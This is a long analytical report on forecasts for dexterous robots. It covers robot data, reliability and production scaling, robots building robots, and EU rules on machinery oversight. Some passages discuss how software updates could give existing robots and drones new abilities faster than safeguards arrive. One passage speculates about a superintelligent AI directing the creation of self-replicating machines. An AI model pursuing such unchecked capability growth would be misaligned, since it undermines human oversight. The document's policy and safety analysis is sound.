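Brooks's date also depends on a separate rule of thumb. Understanding AI (2026), the newsletter Lee writes for, quotes him as saying he has rarely seen a new technology go from a laboratory demonstration to a deployed robot in less than ten years. In 2025 he thought nobody had yet demonstrated real dexterity, so the ten years had not begun. If the toy and cable tests of 2026 count as the first real demonstrations, his rule implies products in about 2036 or later. They could arrive sooner if better AI shortens the time between demonstration and product.

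### The shortage of robot data

Goldberg's argument is about the quantity of data. He calculates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train language models. Healy estimates that the world has roughly 300,000 hours, or 34 years, of data on robots handling objects. Operating robots remotely adds to this slowly, because each hour of work produces only one hour of data. Even a thousand operators, each recording 2,000 hours a year, would take more than 400 years to record 100,000 years of data.

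But nobody knows whether a robot needs 100,000 years of experience. Reading time is an odd unit for the comparison, because an hour of looking provides far more raw data than an hour of reading. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in more bytes through the eyes than a language model gets from text. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on how one measures it. Counting visual data doesn't close the gap, though, because much of what a child sees is repetitive and evolution has given the child a head start.

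Developers are also finding substitutes for operators' time, such as videos of people. Goldberg objects that these videos don't reveal people's exact movements, and that it is hard to work out three-dimensional motion from flat images. But Nvidia's GR00T 2 did better on a real robot when its training included such videos, so they evidently contained something useful, even if they left out force.

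Robots also now need fewer examples to learn each new task. Understanding AI reports that in August 2026 the startup Generalist announced a model that could learn a new task from one human demonstration. Skild AI then said its model could learn tasks lasting up to ten minutes from a single video. Some general-purpose models need no robot demonstrations of a task. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, stood bottles upright with real robot arms, though slowly.

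Goldberg proposes another way to get data, which is to use conventional methods to make a robot good enough to sell, then let it collect data as it works, as Waymo's taxis do. If 100,000 robots each worked 20 hours a day, they would gather 100,000 years of experience in about 14 months. However, the robots would have to be useful before they had that data, and robots that sort parcels would learn little about working in a kitchen.

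The variety of the data may therefore matter more than the number of hours. Rivière and Denain think the main bottleneck is transfer to new objects, places and tasks. Pete Florence, Generalist's chief executive, says his company has basically solved the problem of unfamiliar backgrounds. As an example of what remains hard, he describes a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip and is then handed a backpack with buckles.

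Broad training seems to widen the range of tasks a robot can learn. The Toyota Research Institute trained a model on broad data, adapted it to each task, and compared it with models trained on only one task. In 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones, the broadly trained model matched or beat the single-task models on nearly every task. This is evidence that robots can learn new jobs more easily, but because developers still had to adapt the model, it doesn't show that a robot can start work in an unfamiliar house right away.

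### How reliable a robot has to be

Deepu Talla, who heads robotics at Nvidia, measures reliability in "nines", where two nines means 99% and three means 99.9%. EE World reports his estimate that a warehouse vehicle needs two or three nines, a self-driving car six to eight and a surgical robot fifteen. Nobody could confirm by testing that a robot had reached fifteen nines, which means one failure in a quadrillion movements. A robot making a thousand movements a second would need more than 30,000 years to make a quadrillion.

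The lower figures are more useful. Each extra nine of reliability means failing one-tenth as often. Even with an AI agent supervising it, GR00T 2 failed to assemble two or three toys in every hundred, so it fell short of two nines (99%) on a job its developers had prepared for.

Lee thinks the later nines of reliability are especially hard to forecast. He says Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and observers who tried to extrapolate from there found it very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%. Among practitioners in Healy's survey, 68% named edge cases (unusual situations that a system handles badly) as a bottleneck and 66% named reliability. Safety and regulation came last of the seven options, at 40%.

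Some failures have little to do with AI. Agility Robotics found that a few of its humanoids fell over when they crouched but worked normally once they stood up again. A circuit board in the leg had flexed over thousands of steps until crouching disconnected a cable. Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, can work for only 5 to 15 minutes before it has to stop for 10, because its motors overheat. A more intelligent controller could put less strain on the motors, but it couldn't stop a circuit board from wearing out.

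The case for faster progress is that many jobs don't need extremely high reliability. A laundry robot that drops one sock in fifty is still useful if it picks the sock up again, but a kitchen robot couldn't drop pans of hot oil at that rate and be useful. Checking and retrying can also be an easy way to raise reliability. In the toy tests, supervision by an AI agent prevented most failures without any change to the robot's body. The need for reliability should therefore delay work near people and fragile objects much more than it delays sorting parcels.

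### Bodies or minds

Better AI could quickly make existing robots less clumsy if the problem is poor control, but if the problem is their bodies, engineers will have to develop better hands, motors and batteries. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Cotra leans towards control as the bigger problem, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. Lee points to the human hand's touch sensors and precise movements, and to the human body's low energy use, durability and ability to heal. He thinks steel and plastic may never match living tissue at some tasks.

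Having a person operate a robot remotely helps show whether its failures come from the hardware or from the software controlling it. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, says today's hardware is "incredibly capable" when a person controls it, and that anyone who blames the hardware is making excuses. On the Physical AI Leaderboard in November, a person operating the arm was much more reliable than the best model, which suggests that better control alone could prevent most of the model's failures.

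This supports Cotra for the simple picking jobs in that test. It is much weaker evidence about lighting a match, because a person working through a gripper with no sense of touch would fumble too. The useful comparison for each job is between the robot, a person operating it and a person using their own hands. The difference between the robot and its operator mostly reflects control, and the difference between the operator and the person using their hands reflects the robot's body and the remote connection.

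Even if control is the problem, fixing it may take a long time. Frank Park, who wrote a standard robotics textbook, thinks vision-language-action models are "doomed to fail". He wants to replace them with systems that can learn basic physics, such as force and acceleration, from the start. Tedrake instead wants more data and larger pretrained models, but he also says robots are still bad and progress will take time.

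Lee accepts that if robots were cheap and reliable, they could do most tasks even with bad hands, perhaps after people had redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. Redesigning machines would be practical in a new factory, but much less so for a plumber's robot, which has to deal with whatever is behind the wall of an old house.

### Whether AI research would speed up robotics

Cotra's forecast assumes big increases in the general intelligence of AI as well as steady work on robots. Such increases could come from AI automating AI research, but experts disagree about how much this would speed up progress. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that, in the next few years, AI would make six years of progress in two. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who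 are generalists with strong forecasting records.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take the possibility seriously but say AI can't yet do open-ended research, despite its rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to check. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced.

Robotics includes both kinds of work. An AI agent that practises inserting a graphics card can check fairly easily whether the card is in its slot, and Nvidia's coding agents improved in this way. It is harder to work out why a few robots out of many have started falling over when they crouch, or to invent a good way of recording touch. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, AI should speed up the practice of particular skills first and the basic research later.

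Physical experiments also limit the gain. Suppose that running machines takes up a share p of the time needed to develop a robot, and AI makes everything else k times faster. The overall speed-up is:

speed-up = 1 / (p + (1 − p) / k)

If half of a project's time goes to running machines and the other half to thinking, making the thinking ten times faster would speed up the whole project only 1.8 times. Even instant thinking would only double its speed.

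Developers can raise this limit by running more machines at once. The test of 30,000 attempts that would take one robot 1,200 hours would take a hundred robots 12 hours. Learning is harder to divide up than testing. In the Nvidia project, eight agents together mastered a task only about two and a half times as fast as one agent. Wear is even harder to speed up, because running a thousand robots for a day may not reveal a part that fails after a year. Engineers can accelerate some wear by running parts hot or under heavy loads, but they have to know which conditions to exaggerate.

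Accurate simulation would reduce p directly, because it replaces time on real machines with computing. Goldberg says practice in simulation works well for running and acrobatics but has not worked for useful manual tasks. Talla is more optimistic and says simulation is now good enough to test many uses that involve rigid objects, though soft objects are still harder to simulate.

Cotra also considers a route that needs no humanoids. A superintelligent AI might direct laboratory work that produced tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological. She finds it hard to give this a very low probability. Lee thinks enough clever AI would probably find something but might take decades. Evidence about today's robots can't settle this disagreement, which is about how quickly an AI far more intelligent than any person could invent new technology.

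### The pace of people and organisations

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may find promising drugs sooner, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues treat such delays as a problem people can work on, and ask how to make drug testing faster.

Robots face similar delays in the workplace. Playter says companies often need two to three years to get used to robots in their buildings before they are ready to buy more. He says forecasts that assume exponential growth rarely allow for this. Talla says that in some factories, new robots have to work with control systems that are 20 or 30 years old. He expects AI agents to write the software that connects the two, so better AI could shorten this delay.

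People who have deployed robots seem more worried about systems integration than investors are. In Healy's survey on what would matter most over the next five years, founders and executives chose systems integration over foundation models by 44% to 17%, while investors preferred foundation models by 33% to 24%.

These delays don't directly affect what a robot can do in a laboratory. But if Goldberg is right that robots will get much of their data from paid work, they will learn more slowly if companies delay buying them or customers refuse to share recordings from inside their homes.

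### Two track records

Forecasts about self-driving cars, the most familiar kind of robot, were much too optimistic. In 2015, Chris Urmson, then head of Google's self-driving project, said his 11-year-old son could get a driving licence in four and a half years and that his team was committed to making sure he never did. In 2016, Ford said it would mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021, and Lyft's president expected self-driving cars to provide most of the company's rides within five years. A decade later, Waymo runs robotaxis in 11 cities, and nobody can buy a fully self-driving car. The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins say that teaching robots to handle objects now feels like self-driving cars did in 2015.

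Recent forecasts have more often underestimated AI progress than overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, but that AI experts did too. In the December 2024 survey that produced the dates of 2042 and 2098, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd says AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The researchers' date for mathematics therefore looks about 28 years too late, which gives reason to suspect that their dates for other tasks are also too late.

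Cotra's own record supports this. In 2020, she published a forecast centred on the 2050s for artificial general intelligence, or AI that roughly matches people across most mental work. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls that date about twenty years too late, although this is a judgement about where AI is heading, since artificial general intelligence hasn't arrived yet.

Even forecasts that many people considered extreme have been only moderately too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI automating its own research within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of its writers, checked its numerical predictions and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75% (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026).

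The two track records conflict less than they seem to. Todd's examples concern software, mathematics and company revenue, not robots. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output so far, which fits the slow spread of self-driving cars. The people who predicted self-driving cars too early worked for companies that were building them or planning to use them, and Todd found that AI company leaders were also slightly too optimistic, whereas most of the forecasters who expected AI advances too late were outsiders. It is therefore reasonable to expect robots to have the skill somewhat later than Huang predicts and somewhat earlier than the surveyed researchers do.

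Robots have also beaten some expectations, and Holson now expects home robots sooner than he did before. In 2025, the fastest robot at Beijing's humanoid games took more than 20 seconds to run 100 metres. In 2026, a robot ran it in 8.86 seconds, well under the human world record. But running involves little contact with anything except the floor, so this shows how fast balance and motors are improving and is almost no evidence of progress with hands.

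The history of self-driving cars is probably the better guide to how soon robots will be skilled enough to work in homes, where unusual situations are common and some mistakes injure people. The recent history of AI is a better guide for jobs like those in a parcel warehouse, where existing hardware is good enough and a failed attempt wastes only a few seconds.

### What would change each side's mind

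Cotra and Lee agree on much of what to watch. Cotra would like to see graphs of how good robot hands are and how many humanoids companies make. She would also want to know whether anyone could build an excellent hand for $100 million. If so, the obstacle would be cost rather than a lack of knowledge. If general-purpose robot models stopped improving over the next couple of years, she would expect self-sufficiency through robots to take longer. Lee would expect it sooner if the number of humanoids rose quickly while repairs became rarer and cheaper, even if the robots weren't very good.

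Lee and Cotra would interpret some evidence differently. If specialised machines spread quickly through chip factories and power stations but companies made few humanoids, Lee would take this as a sign that people will remain essential for the last part of each job. Cotra would count it as progress if the number of people AI needs was falling.

The strongest evidence against Brooks's argument would be a robot with no sense of touch that could do delicate work with objects it had never practised on. A good first test would be a box of matches from a different manufacturer. His argument would look much stronger if companies collected ten times as much video and their robots still crushed or dropped unfamiliar objects.

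In January 2026, Holson published a second set of challenges for robots, including making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. More than seven months later, Understanding AI found no announced solution to any of them. Success would suggest that the skill is general if it came quickly and without hours of training on each task, but not if it took hundreds of demonstrations per task.

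Home robots could soon provide better evidence than any of these tests. A couple of companies have said they will start putting robots in homes by the end of 2026, although Understanding AI expects the numbers to be small and some of the robots to depend heavily on remote operators. One of the companies, 1X, won't include families with young children in its trial. If companies published how many minutes a day a person had to steer each robot over a year in the same homes, forecasters could directly measure how quickly the robots were learning to operate without help.

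## From a working robot to millions

Suppose a company finished a robot tomorrow that could do most manual work. It could copy the software to a million machines within days, but building those machines would take years. That would give people extra time to prepare after seeing what the robot could do.

### How many humanoids companies make now

Robot makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025. That brought the total for the first nine months to more than 38,000, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), which cites the market researcher Counterpoint. In August, Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) forecast more than 50,000 for the year. GDN Online (2026) reports that a rival firm, Smart Analytics Global,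 counted 19,100 in the first half, compared with Counterpoint's 22,000, but expects about 60,000 for the year.

Few of these robots do ordinary manual work. In the first half of the year, more than 60% went into entertainment, research or the production of training data, while 13% went to factories and 5% to warehouses. Most third-quarter growth came from places that serve the public, such as theme parks and shops, while factory and warehouse projects were still proofs of concept, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). The sales figures show that companies can build humanoids in quantity, but they are weak evidence that many customers want the robots for their labour.

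Carmakers expect this to change. The Toyota group plans to put 400,000 robots in its factories from 2028, though it hasn't said how many will be humanoids, and Hyundai plans to use 25,000 of Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoids, according to *Toyota направит 400 тысяч роботов на собственные заводы с 2028 года* (2026).

### What a jump in demand could do

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) imagine that robots become able to do most manual work and that demand for them leaps at the end of 2027. They assume that money would no longer be a constraint and that people would still run the factories, and they set aside the possibility of robots building robots.

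The researchers first looked at how quickly production grew in past emergencies. US output of fighter planes multiplied by 1.25 a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War and by 2.8 a year once it had, so the yearly multiplier became about 2.2 times as large. For Soviet tanks, it became about 1.4 times as large. Output of four-legged robots now multiplies by about 2.3 a year. If that multiplier increased by a similar factor, output would double every five to eight months.

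These comparisons may be too optimistic, because wartime governments could order car factories to make tanks. But a robot that could replace most manual workers might attract more money than any wartime programme did.

Denain and Rivière estimate that, with unlimited money, a new factory would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although an American company could convert a car plant in six to ten months. They also estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would require about as much floor space as 20 of Tesla's largest plants and between 40,000 and 120,000 factory workers.

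The scarcest part is the precision reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. A typical humanoid contains 20 to 40 reducers. Six of them are of a type with a world output of about 3 million a year, which is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids even if no other buyers used them. Skilled hands with many small joints could triple the number of reducers each robot needs. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least quadruple by 2030, and think a jump in demand could raise it 10 to 30 times.

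| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Possible yearly rate at the end of 2030, after the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million clearly achievable, 5–10 million plausible |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million clearly achievable, 8–15 million most likely |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years | No figure given |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | 150–600 million, judging by past emergencies |
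| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million achievable, 300–500 million ambitious |

For established types of robot, such as arms, the report suggests production doubling every 10 to 16 months after the jump. Production of arms would then reach roughly 3 to 8 million a year by the end of 2030.

Ordinary market forecasts are much lower. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts that humanoid shipments will pass 510,000 in 2030. Existing factories could make almost enough reducers for that many robots. The forecasts differ mainly over whether robots will suddenly become useful enough for everyone to want one.

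### Twelve doublings

Going from 20,000 robots a year, slightly more than the number of humanoids made in 2025, to 100 million a year means multiplying production by 5,000:

number of doublings = log₂(100,000,000 / 20,000) ≈ 12.3

This takes about twelve years if production doubles once a year, or six if it doubles twice a year. The slower rate is close to IDC's forecast, and the faster one is the recent trend for humanoids. Starting from the third quarter's pace of about 64,000 a year would remove fewer than two of the twelve doublings, so the time needed depends much more on how fast production grows than on where it starts.

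The recent trend probably won't last. Denain and Rivière point out that it is far easier to double production from a few hundred robots than from 500,000, and that most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing.

### Robots that wear out

Production figures count the robots that leave the factory, but some of those robots will soon break. Once production has been steady for longer than a robot lasts:

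robots at work = robots made per year × working life in years × share of that life spent out of repair

If companies make 100 million robots a year, and each lasts ten years and spends 5% of that time in the workshop, 950 million are working at any one time. If each lasts two years and spends half that time in the workshop, only 100 million are working.

A short robot lifespan matters less while production is growing fast, because most of the robots are new. If production has doubled every year and just reached 100 million a year, about 144 million robots exist if they last ten years, and 108 million if they last two. Durability therefore affects the eventual size of the robot population more than its early growth.

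How long a robot lasts also has a large effect on its hourly cost. The title of a commentary by Chaddha and Minevich (2026), *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, gives an idea of the uncertainty. A $30,000 robot costs $2 an hour if it lasts 15,000 working hours but $35 an hour if it lasts about 860, excluding electricity, repairs and supervision.

There is little public evidence on how long humanoids last. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* reports that the Figure robot at BMW's American plant worked about 1,250 hours in 11 months, which is roughly 16% of the hours in that period. BMW may not have needed it more often, so this low usage doesn't prove that the robot broke down often. But Life.ru's *Дорогие и недостаточно надёжные* (2026), which summarizes an article in The Economist, gives unreliable mechanisms and limited durability as reasons humanoids aren't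 ready to replace workers on a large scale.

### Lee's ten to twenty years

In his debate with Cotra, Lee estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with a person's physical abilities to 100 million or a billion robots that are affordable and easy to repair. He accepts that costs fall predictably once mass production begins. Repairs are harder to forecast, and he thinks a robot that had to return to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor would never pay for itself.

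AgiBot, the largest humanoid maker, had built 20,000 humanoids by September. It told Global Times (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026) that supply chains, quality control and long-term maintenance are entirely different challenges from making a prototype work.

Lee's main example is Starship's pavement delivery robot. Six years before the debate, he saw it working well on a university campus and wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though the hardware needed no breakthrough. Lee suspects that the company had to make the robots more reliable and easier to repair, still needed people to maintain them, and earned too little on each delivery to expand faster.

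His other example, Waymo, has grown faster. Its paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, more than three doublings in about two years (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). The fleet has grown more slowly, from 3,000 cars in February to roughly 4,000 in October. Waymo reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). To reach that, a fleet that grew by a third in eight months would have to grow fivefold in the next fourteen.

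Waymo's history supports Lee's view that the whole process takes a long time, but it also suggests that growth can be quick once the product works. However, Michael Brous, chief financial officer of Lyft, which looks after some of Waymo's cars, said robotaxis would take "a long time" to reach a meaningful scale because of hardware, regulation, operations and public hostility to AI (Sriram, *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end*).

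### Robots that build robots

Production could grow much faster if robots made more robots. Tesla and Figure already plan production lines that use robots, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. Forethought describes how, once machines can do all the physical work involved, robots could build factories that make more robots, which would then build more factories. Many kinds of machine would make one another's parts, so no single robot would need to copy itself.

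One of Forethought's two estimates of the first doubling time compares the value of factories with the value of what they produce. If a factory worth $1 billion makes $1 billion of new equipment a year, equipment can double in a year. In 2022, American manufacturers had about $2.10 of buildings and machines for every $1 of value they added, which implies a doubling in about two years. Forethought thinks clever AI management could make this two to four times faster, cutting the doubling time to a year or less.

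The other method estimates how soon a robot could pay for its own construction. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, as productively as the best workers, might be worth six times as much, or $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Adding the cost of new factories, and the extra expense of building them quickly, raises the estimate to between one and two years. Forethought then halves that estimate, assuming that AI takes over design and management and that this work could be half the cost of a robot.

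These calculations are rough. Forethought puts the first doubling at about a year, but according to the end of the note's appendix, early doublings would probably take a few years.

Later doublings could be quicker, because companies usually find cheaper ways to make things as they make more of them. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, and the first doubling takes a year, the twelve doublings in the earlier example take less than six years instead of twelve. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that investors could fund new robots before the existing ones had earned enough to pay for them, so the main limit would be the speed of construction.

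Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, an article in AI Frontiers, uses more detailed data. The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The calculation is easiest to follow for an economy that makes only one product and reinvests everything it can:

g = (1 − a) / b − d

Here g is the growth rate, a is the share of output used up in production, b is the equipment needed for each unit of yearly output, and d is the share of equipment that wears out each year. With invented values of 0.5 for a, 0.7 for b and 0.1 for d, g is 0.61 and the economy doubles every 1.1 years.

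Binder does the equivalent for 402 American industries at once and finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. If it reinvested only half its output, doubling would take 20 months. Binder writes that making robots and computer chips ten times more expensive would have no significant effect. But *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an earlier and longer version, finds that if factories keep their present hours, a tenfold rise in the cost of replacing workers lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years.

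A yearly doubling also applies to an economy that already consists mostly of machinery, metals and construction. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and services to grow that fast. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that energy production, which it uses as a measure of the whole economy, would first double in four to five years and double again about two years later.

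### What the estimates assume

Forethought and Binder both assume that machines can do every job needed to make more machines. The economists Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which every task is essential, so even unlimited output of some tasks leaves total output limited by the others. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short.

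Twenty-fold growth is a little over four doublings, so this is a good answer if people can easily move to the remaining jobs. The answer is weaker if those jobs are at a remote mine or need years of experience with a particular chip-making machine. The economy could then run short of the right workers after one or two doublings, even while plenty of other people are looking for work.

Metal ores are a smaller problem. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its cost would slow growth only slightly. Specialised parts could cause more trouble. In an online discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one commenter argued that advanced computer chips could delay everything because their factories are complex and slow to expand. The reply was that chips are a small share of the equipment needed, but that a shortage within a larger industry might not show up in the tables. A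 shortage of precision reducers could be missed in the same way, since a table of 402 industries doesn't list every kind of gearbox. So Denain and Rivière's count of parts is better evidence for the first few years.

Energy would slow growth but not stop it. Power stations are expensive, and Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would make the doubling time closer to two years than one.

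Companies would also need permission to build and use these machines. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) includes regulation among nine arguments against very rapid growth. Binder thinks rules would delay this growth but not prevent it, because the profits would be huge and some state or country would always allow the machines.

A decision in California shows how much one regulator can do. In November 2026, the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after three of them entered a construction zone and another incident involved highway patrol vehicles. Waymo then restricted paid freeway rides everywhere it offered them, according to Sega's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026). But Waymo wants to keep doing business in California. A company making robots in a country that welcomed it would have less reason to comply with California's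 regulators.

A doubling every year is therefore plausible for an economy that is already almost fully automated, but it is a poor forecast for the first few years after robots become skilled. A few million humanoids a year is more realistic for that period.

### Factories, parts and chargers

Slow production would give people warning, because a company can't make millions of humanoids without ordering huge numbers of reducers and spending at least six months building factories. Governments could track both. At present they would need to watch only a few companies, since five shipped 85% of humanoids in the third quarter. But Chinese companies shipped more than 97% in the first half of the year, by Smart Analytics Global's count. Other governments have little control over how many robots these companies make, though they can restrict imports and decide where people may use them.

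Working robots still need charging and repairs. Lyft, for example, opened an 80,000-square-foot depot in Nashville in October, where its staff charge, clean and maintain Waymo's cars. Closing such a depot could take a whole fleet off the road within a day or so.

Robots that often break down give people regular chances to inspect them. A mechanic who replaces an elbow motor every month could check the robot's software and memory at the same time. If engineers solve the repair problem that Lee describes, robots will become more useful, but people will have fewer of these chances.

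### New abilities for existing machines

If a new model could run on machines that people already own, a company could send it to all of them in days as a software update, without building a new factory. Slow production would then no longer provide years of warning.

Tesla's robotaxis show that a company can avoid some of the wait for a new machine by using better software to give a new job to one that factories already make in large numbers. On 11 November 2026, Tesla had 1,302 robotaxis on the Texas register, according to Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026). Of these, 729 were Model Ys, an ordinary car that Tesla has mass-produced for years, and 573 were Cybercabs, which it designed as robotaxis. In the previous two weeks it had added 222 Model Ys and no Cybercabs. The register doesn't show how many of the cars were carrying passengers, or whether any had belonged to customers, so this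 isn't an example of private cars becoming robotaxis overnight.

A software update can't change a robot's hardware, however. Most of the 33 million wheeled robots made in 2025 were vacuum cleaners, which have no arms and would be little use in a factory even with better software. Industrial arms would gain more. With a camera and a better model, an arm that has always welded the same seam might learn to handle many different parts, although it would still be bolted to the floor. Some older machines would also need new computers or sensors, and fitting those takes much longer than sending software.

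Drones are probably the greatest concern, because they can already travel long distances and many carry cameras. New software could let them choose their own routes, work in groups or continue a task without a pilot. They are also quicker to make than humanoids. During the war in Ukraine, production of small drones that pilots steer by live video began in small workshops and grew to more than 2 million a year.

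Going from 2025's 16 million drones a year to 100 million would take fewer than three doublings, compared with about twelve for humanoids. At one doubling a year, people would have less than three years to prepare instead of about twelve. They could have even less warning of new abilities in drones already in use, because an update could add those abilities without changing the number of machines an inspector counts.

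## Rules and safeguards for physical AI

A company can send new abilities to its robots in days, but governments take years to write rules for them. The European Union, for example, has until August 2028 to finish its requirements for AI in machinery, four years after its AI Act became law. Delays like this are the main evidence for the last premise of the oversight argument, that safeguards will take longer to build than the capability will take to arrive.

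### The European timetable

The AI Act sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their decisions and stop them safely. The systems must also log events automatically, and developers must keep the logs for at least six months.

The oversight duty works best when a person has time to consider what the AI proposes, such as a bank employee reviewing an AI's advice on a loan. It helps little when a robot arm is half a second from hitting a child.

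These duties were going to apply directly to high-risk AI in machines, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took machinery out of that part of the AI Act. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to a separate law, the Machinery Regulation. The same reform postponed the high-risk duties for other products, partly because technical standards were late and national authorities weren't ready.

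| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, replacing a directive from 2006 | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act duties for high-risk uses, such as some biometric systems | 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
| AI Act duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, postponed from August 2027 |
| New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | 2 August 2028 at the latest |

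In early December 2026, a company selling a household robot in Europe still follows the 2006 machinery directive. If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, yearly output would grow about tenfold before the August 2028 deadline, and it would triple even if production doubled only once a year.

People disagree about whether the reform weakened protection. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational-safety body EUROGIP, says the reform is meant to reorganise the duties so that manufacturers don't have to assess the same machine under two laws, and that its effect will depend on what the Commission writes. An article in Gazete Makina that shares trade unions' concerns calls the change a dangerous step backward, because the AI Act's strictest duties would have covered these machines automatically.

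Some products will be exempt from the AI Act's high-risk duties for longer. For example, a company that lawfully sells one surgical robot before August 2028 can keep selling the same model to private hospitals without meeting those duties until it significantly changes the design.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation addresses several problems that make robots hard to oversee. An emergency stop must work as quickly as possible without creating new dangers, and it can trigger a protective movement first. A machine must not drop what it is holding. A stop that follows these rules suits a robot carrying hot oil better than a simple power switch would. Manufacturers must also treat the emergency stop as a backup to other protection, so safety doesn't depend on people reacting quickly.

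A mobile machine that works autonomously must either stay in an enclosed area or detect people and animals nearby. Where remote supervision is relevant, the supervisor must get warnings of danger and a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing. The supervisor can start the machine, stop it or move it to safety. But the regulation's section on supervision doesn't limit how many machines one person can supervise, so a company could assign its supervisors too many.

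The regulation adds requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". They must not act beyond their "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct them at all times. Where relevant, they must also tell their operators what they are about to do and why.

Limiting a robot to a defined task is easier for a welding arm than for a household robot. If the manufacturer defines the household robot's task as "housework", almost nothing is out of bounds, but if it lists 50 chores, the robot is no longer the general-purpose helper that customers wanted. It is also hard to explain a robot's plan when the robot plans in latent states, which are sets of numbers. A second model could turn those numbers into a sentence, but the sentence might not match what the robot was going to do.

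The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term could cover only machines that keep learning after delivery, or also those whose learned models stay fixed. Intertek (2025), a company that tests products for manufacturers, thinks it probably covers both. Intertek would get more work from this broader reading, but the reading also has a good safety reason behind it, because a fixed model can also behave unpredictably in a new situation. A robot with fixed weights and a growing memory is harder to classify, because its behaviour changes even though its model doesn't.

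The requirement for outside assessment covers only self-evolving systems that use machine learning to perform a safety function, such as detecting people. Suppose a learned model decides where a robot puts the kitchen knives, while a conventional sensor stops the arm if someone comes close. The requirement would not cover the model, even though a badly placed knife could injure a child.

The logging duty has a similar limit. Manufacturers must make it possible to record the safety-related decisions of software that performs safety functions, and to keep those records for a year. In the earlier example of the knives in the open drawer, the log might show that the robot checked for people before it moved, but it would not have to show that the robot was still acting as if the drawer held plastic tubs. The regulation also reserves these records for authorities checking whether the machine complies,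 so it gives an injured family no right to see them.

### Standards for machines that can fall over

Laws set general requirements, and technical standards describe how engineers can meet them. In Europe, if a manufacturer follows an officially recognised standard, its product is presumed to comply with the law. But in August 2026, EUROGIP reported that there were still no such standards for AI under the Machinery Regulation.

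International standards for robots also leave gaps. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and ISO 13482 covers personal-care and other service robots. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't address industrial settings. Neither standard therefore fully covers a humanoid walking through a factory. The standard for driverless industrial trucks doesn't cover it either, because it excludes machines that have to balance.

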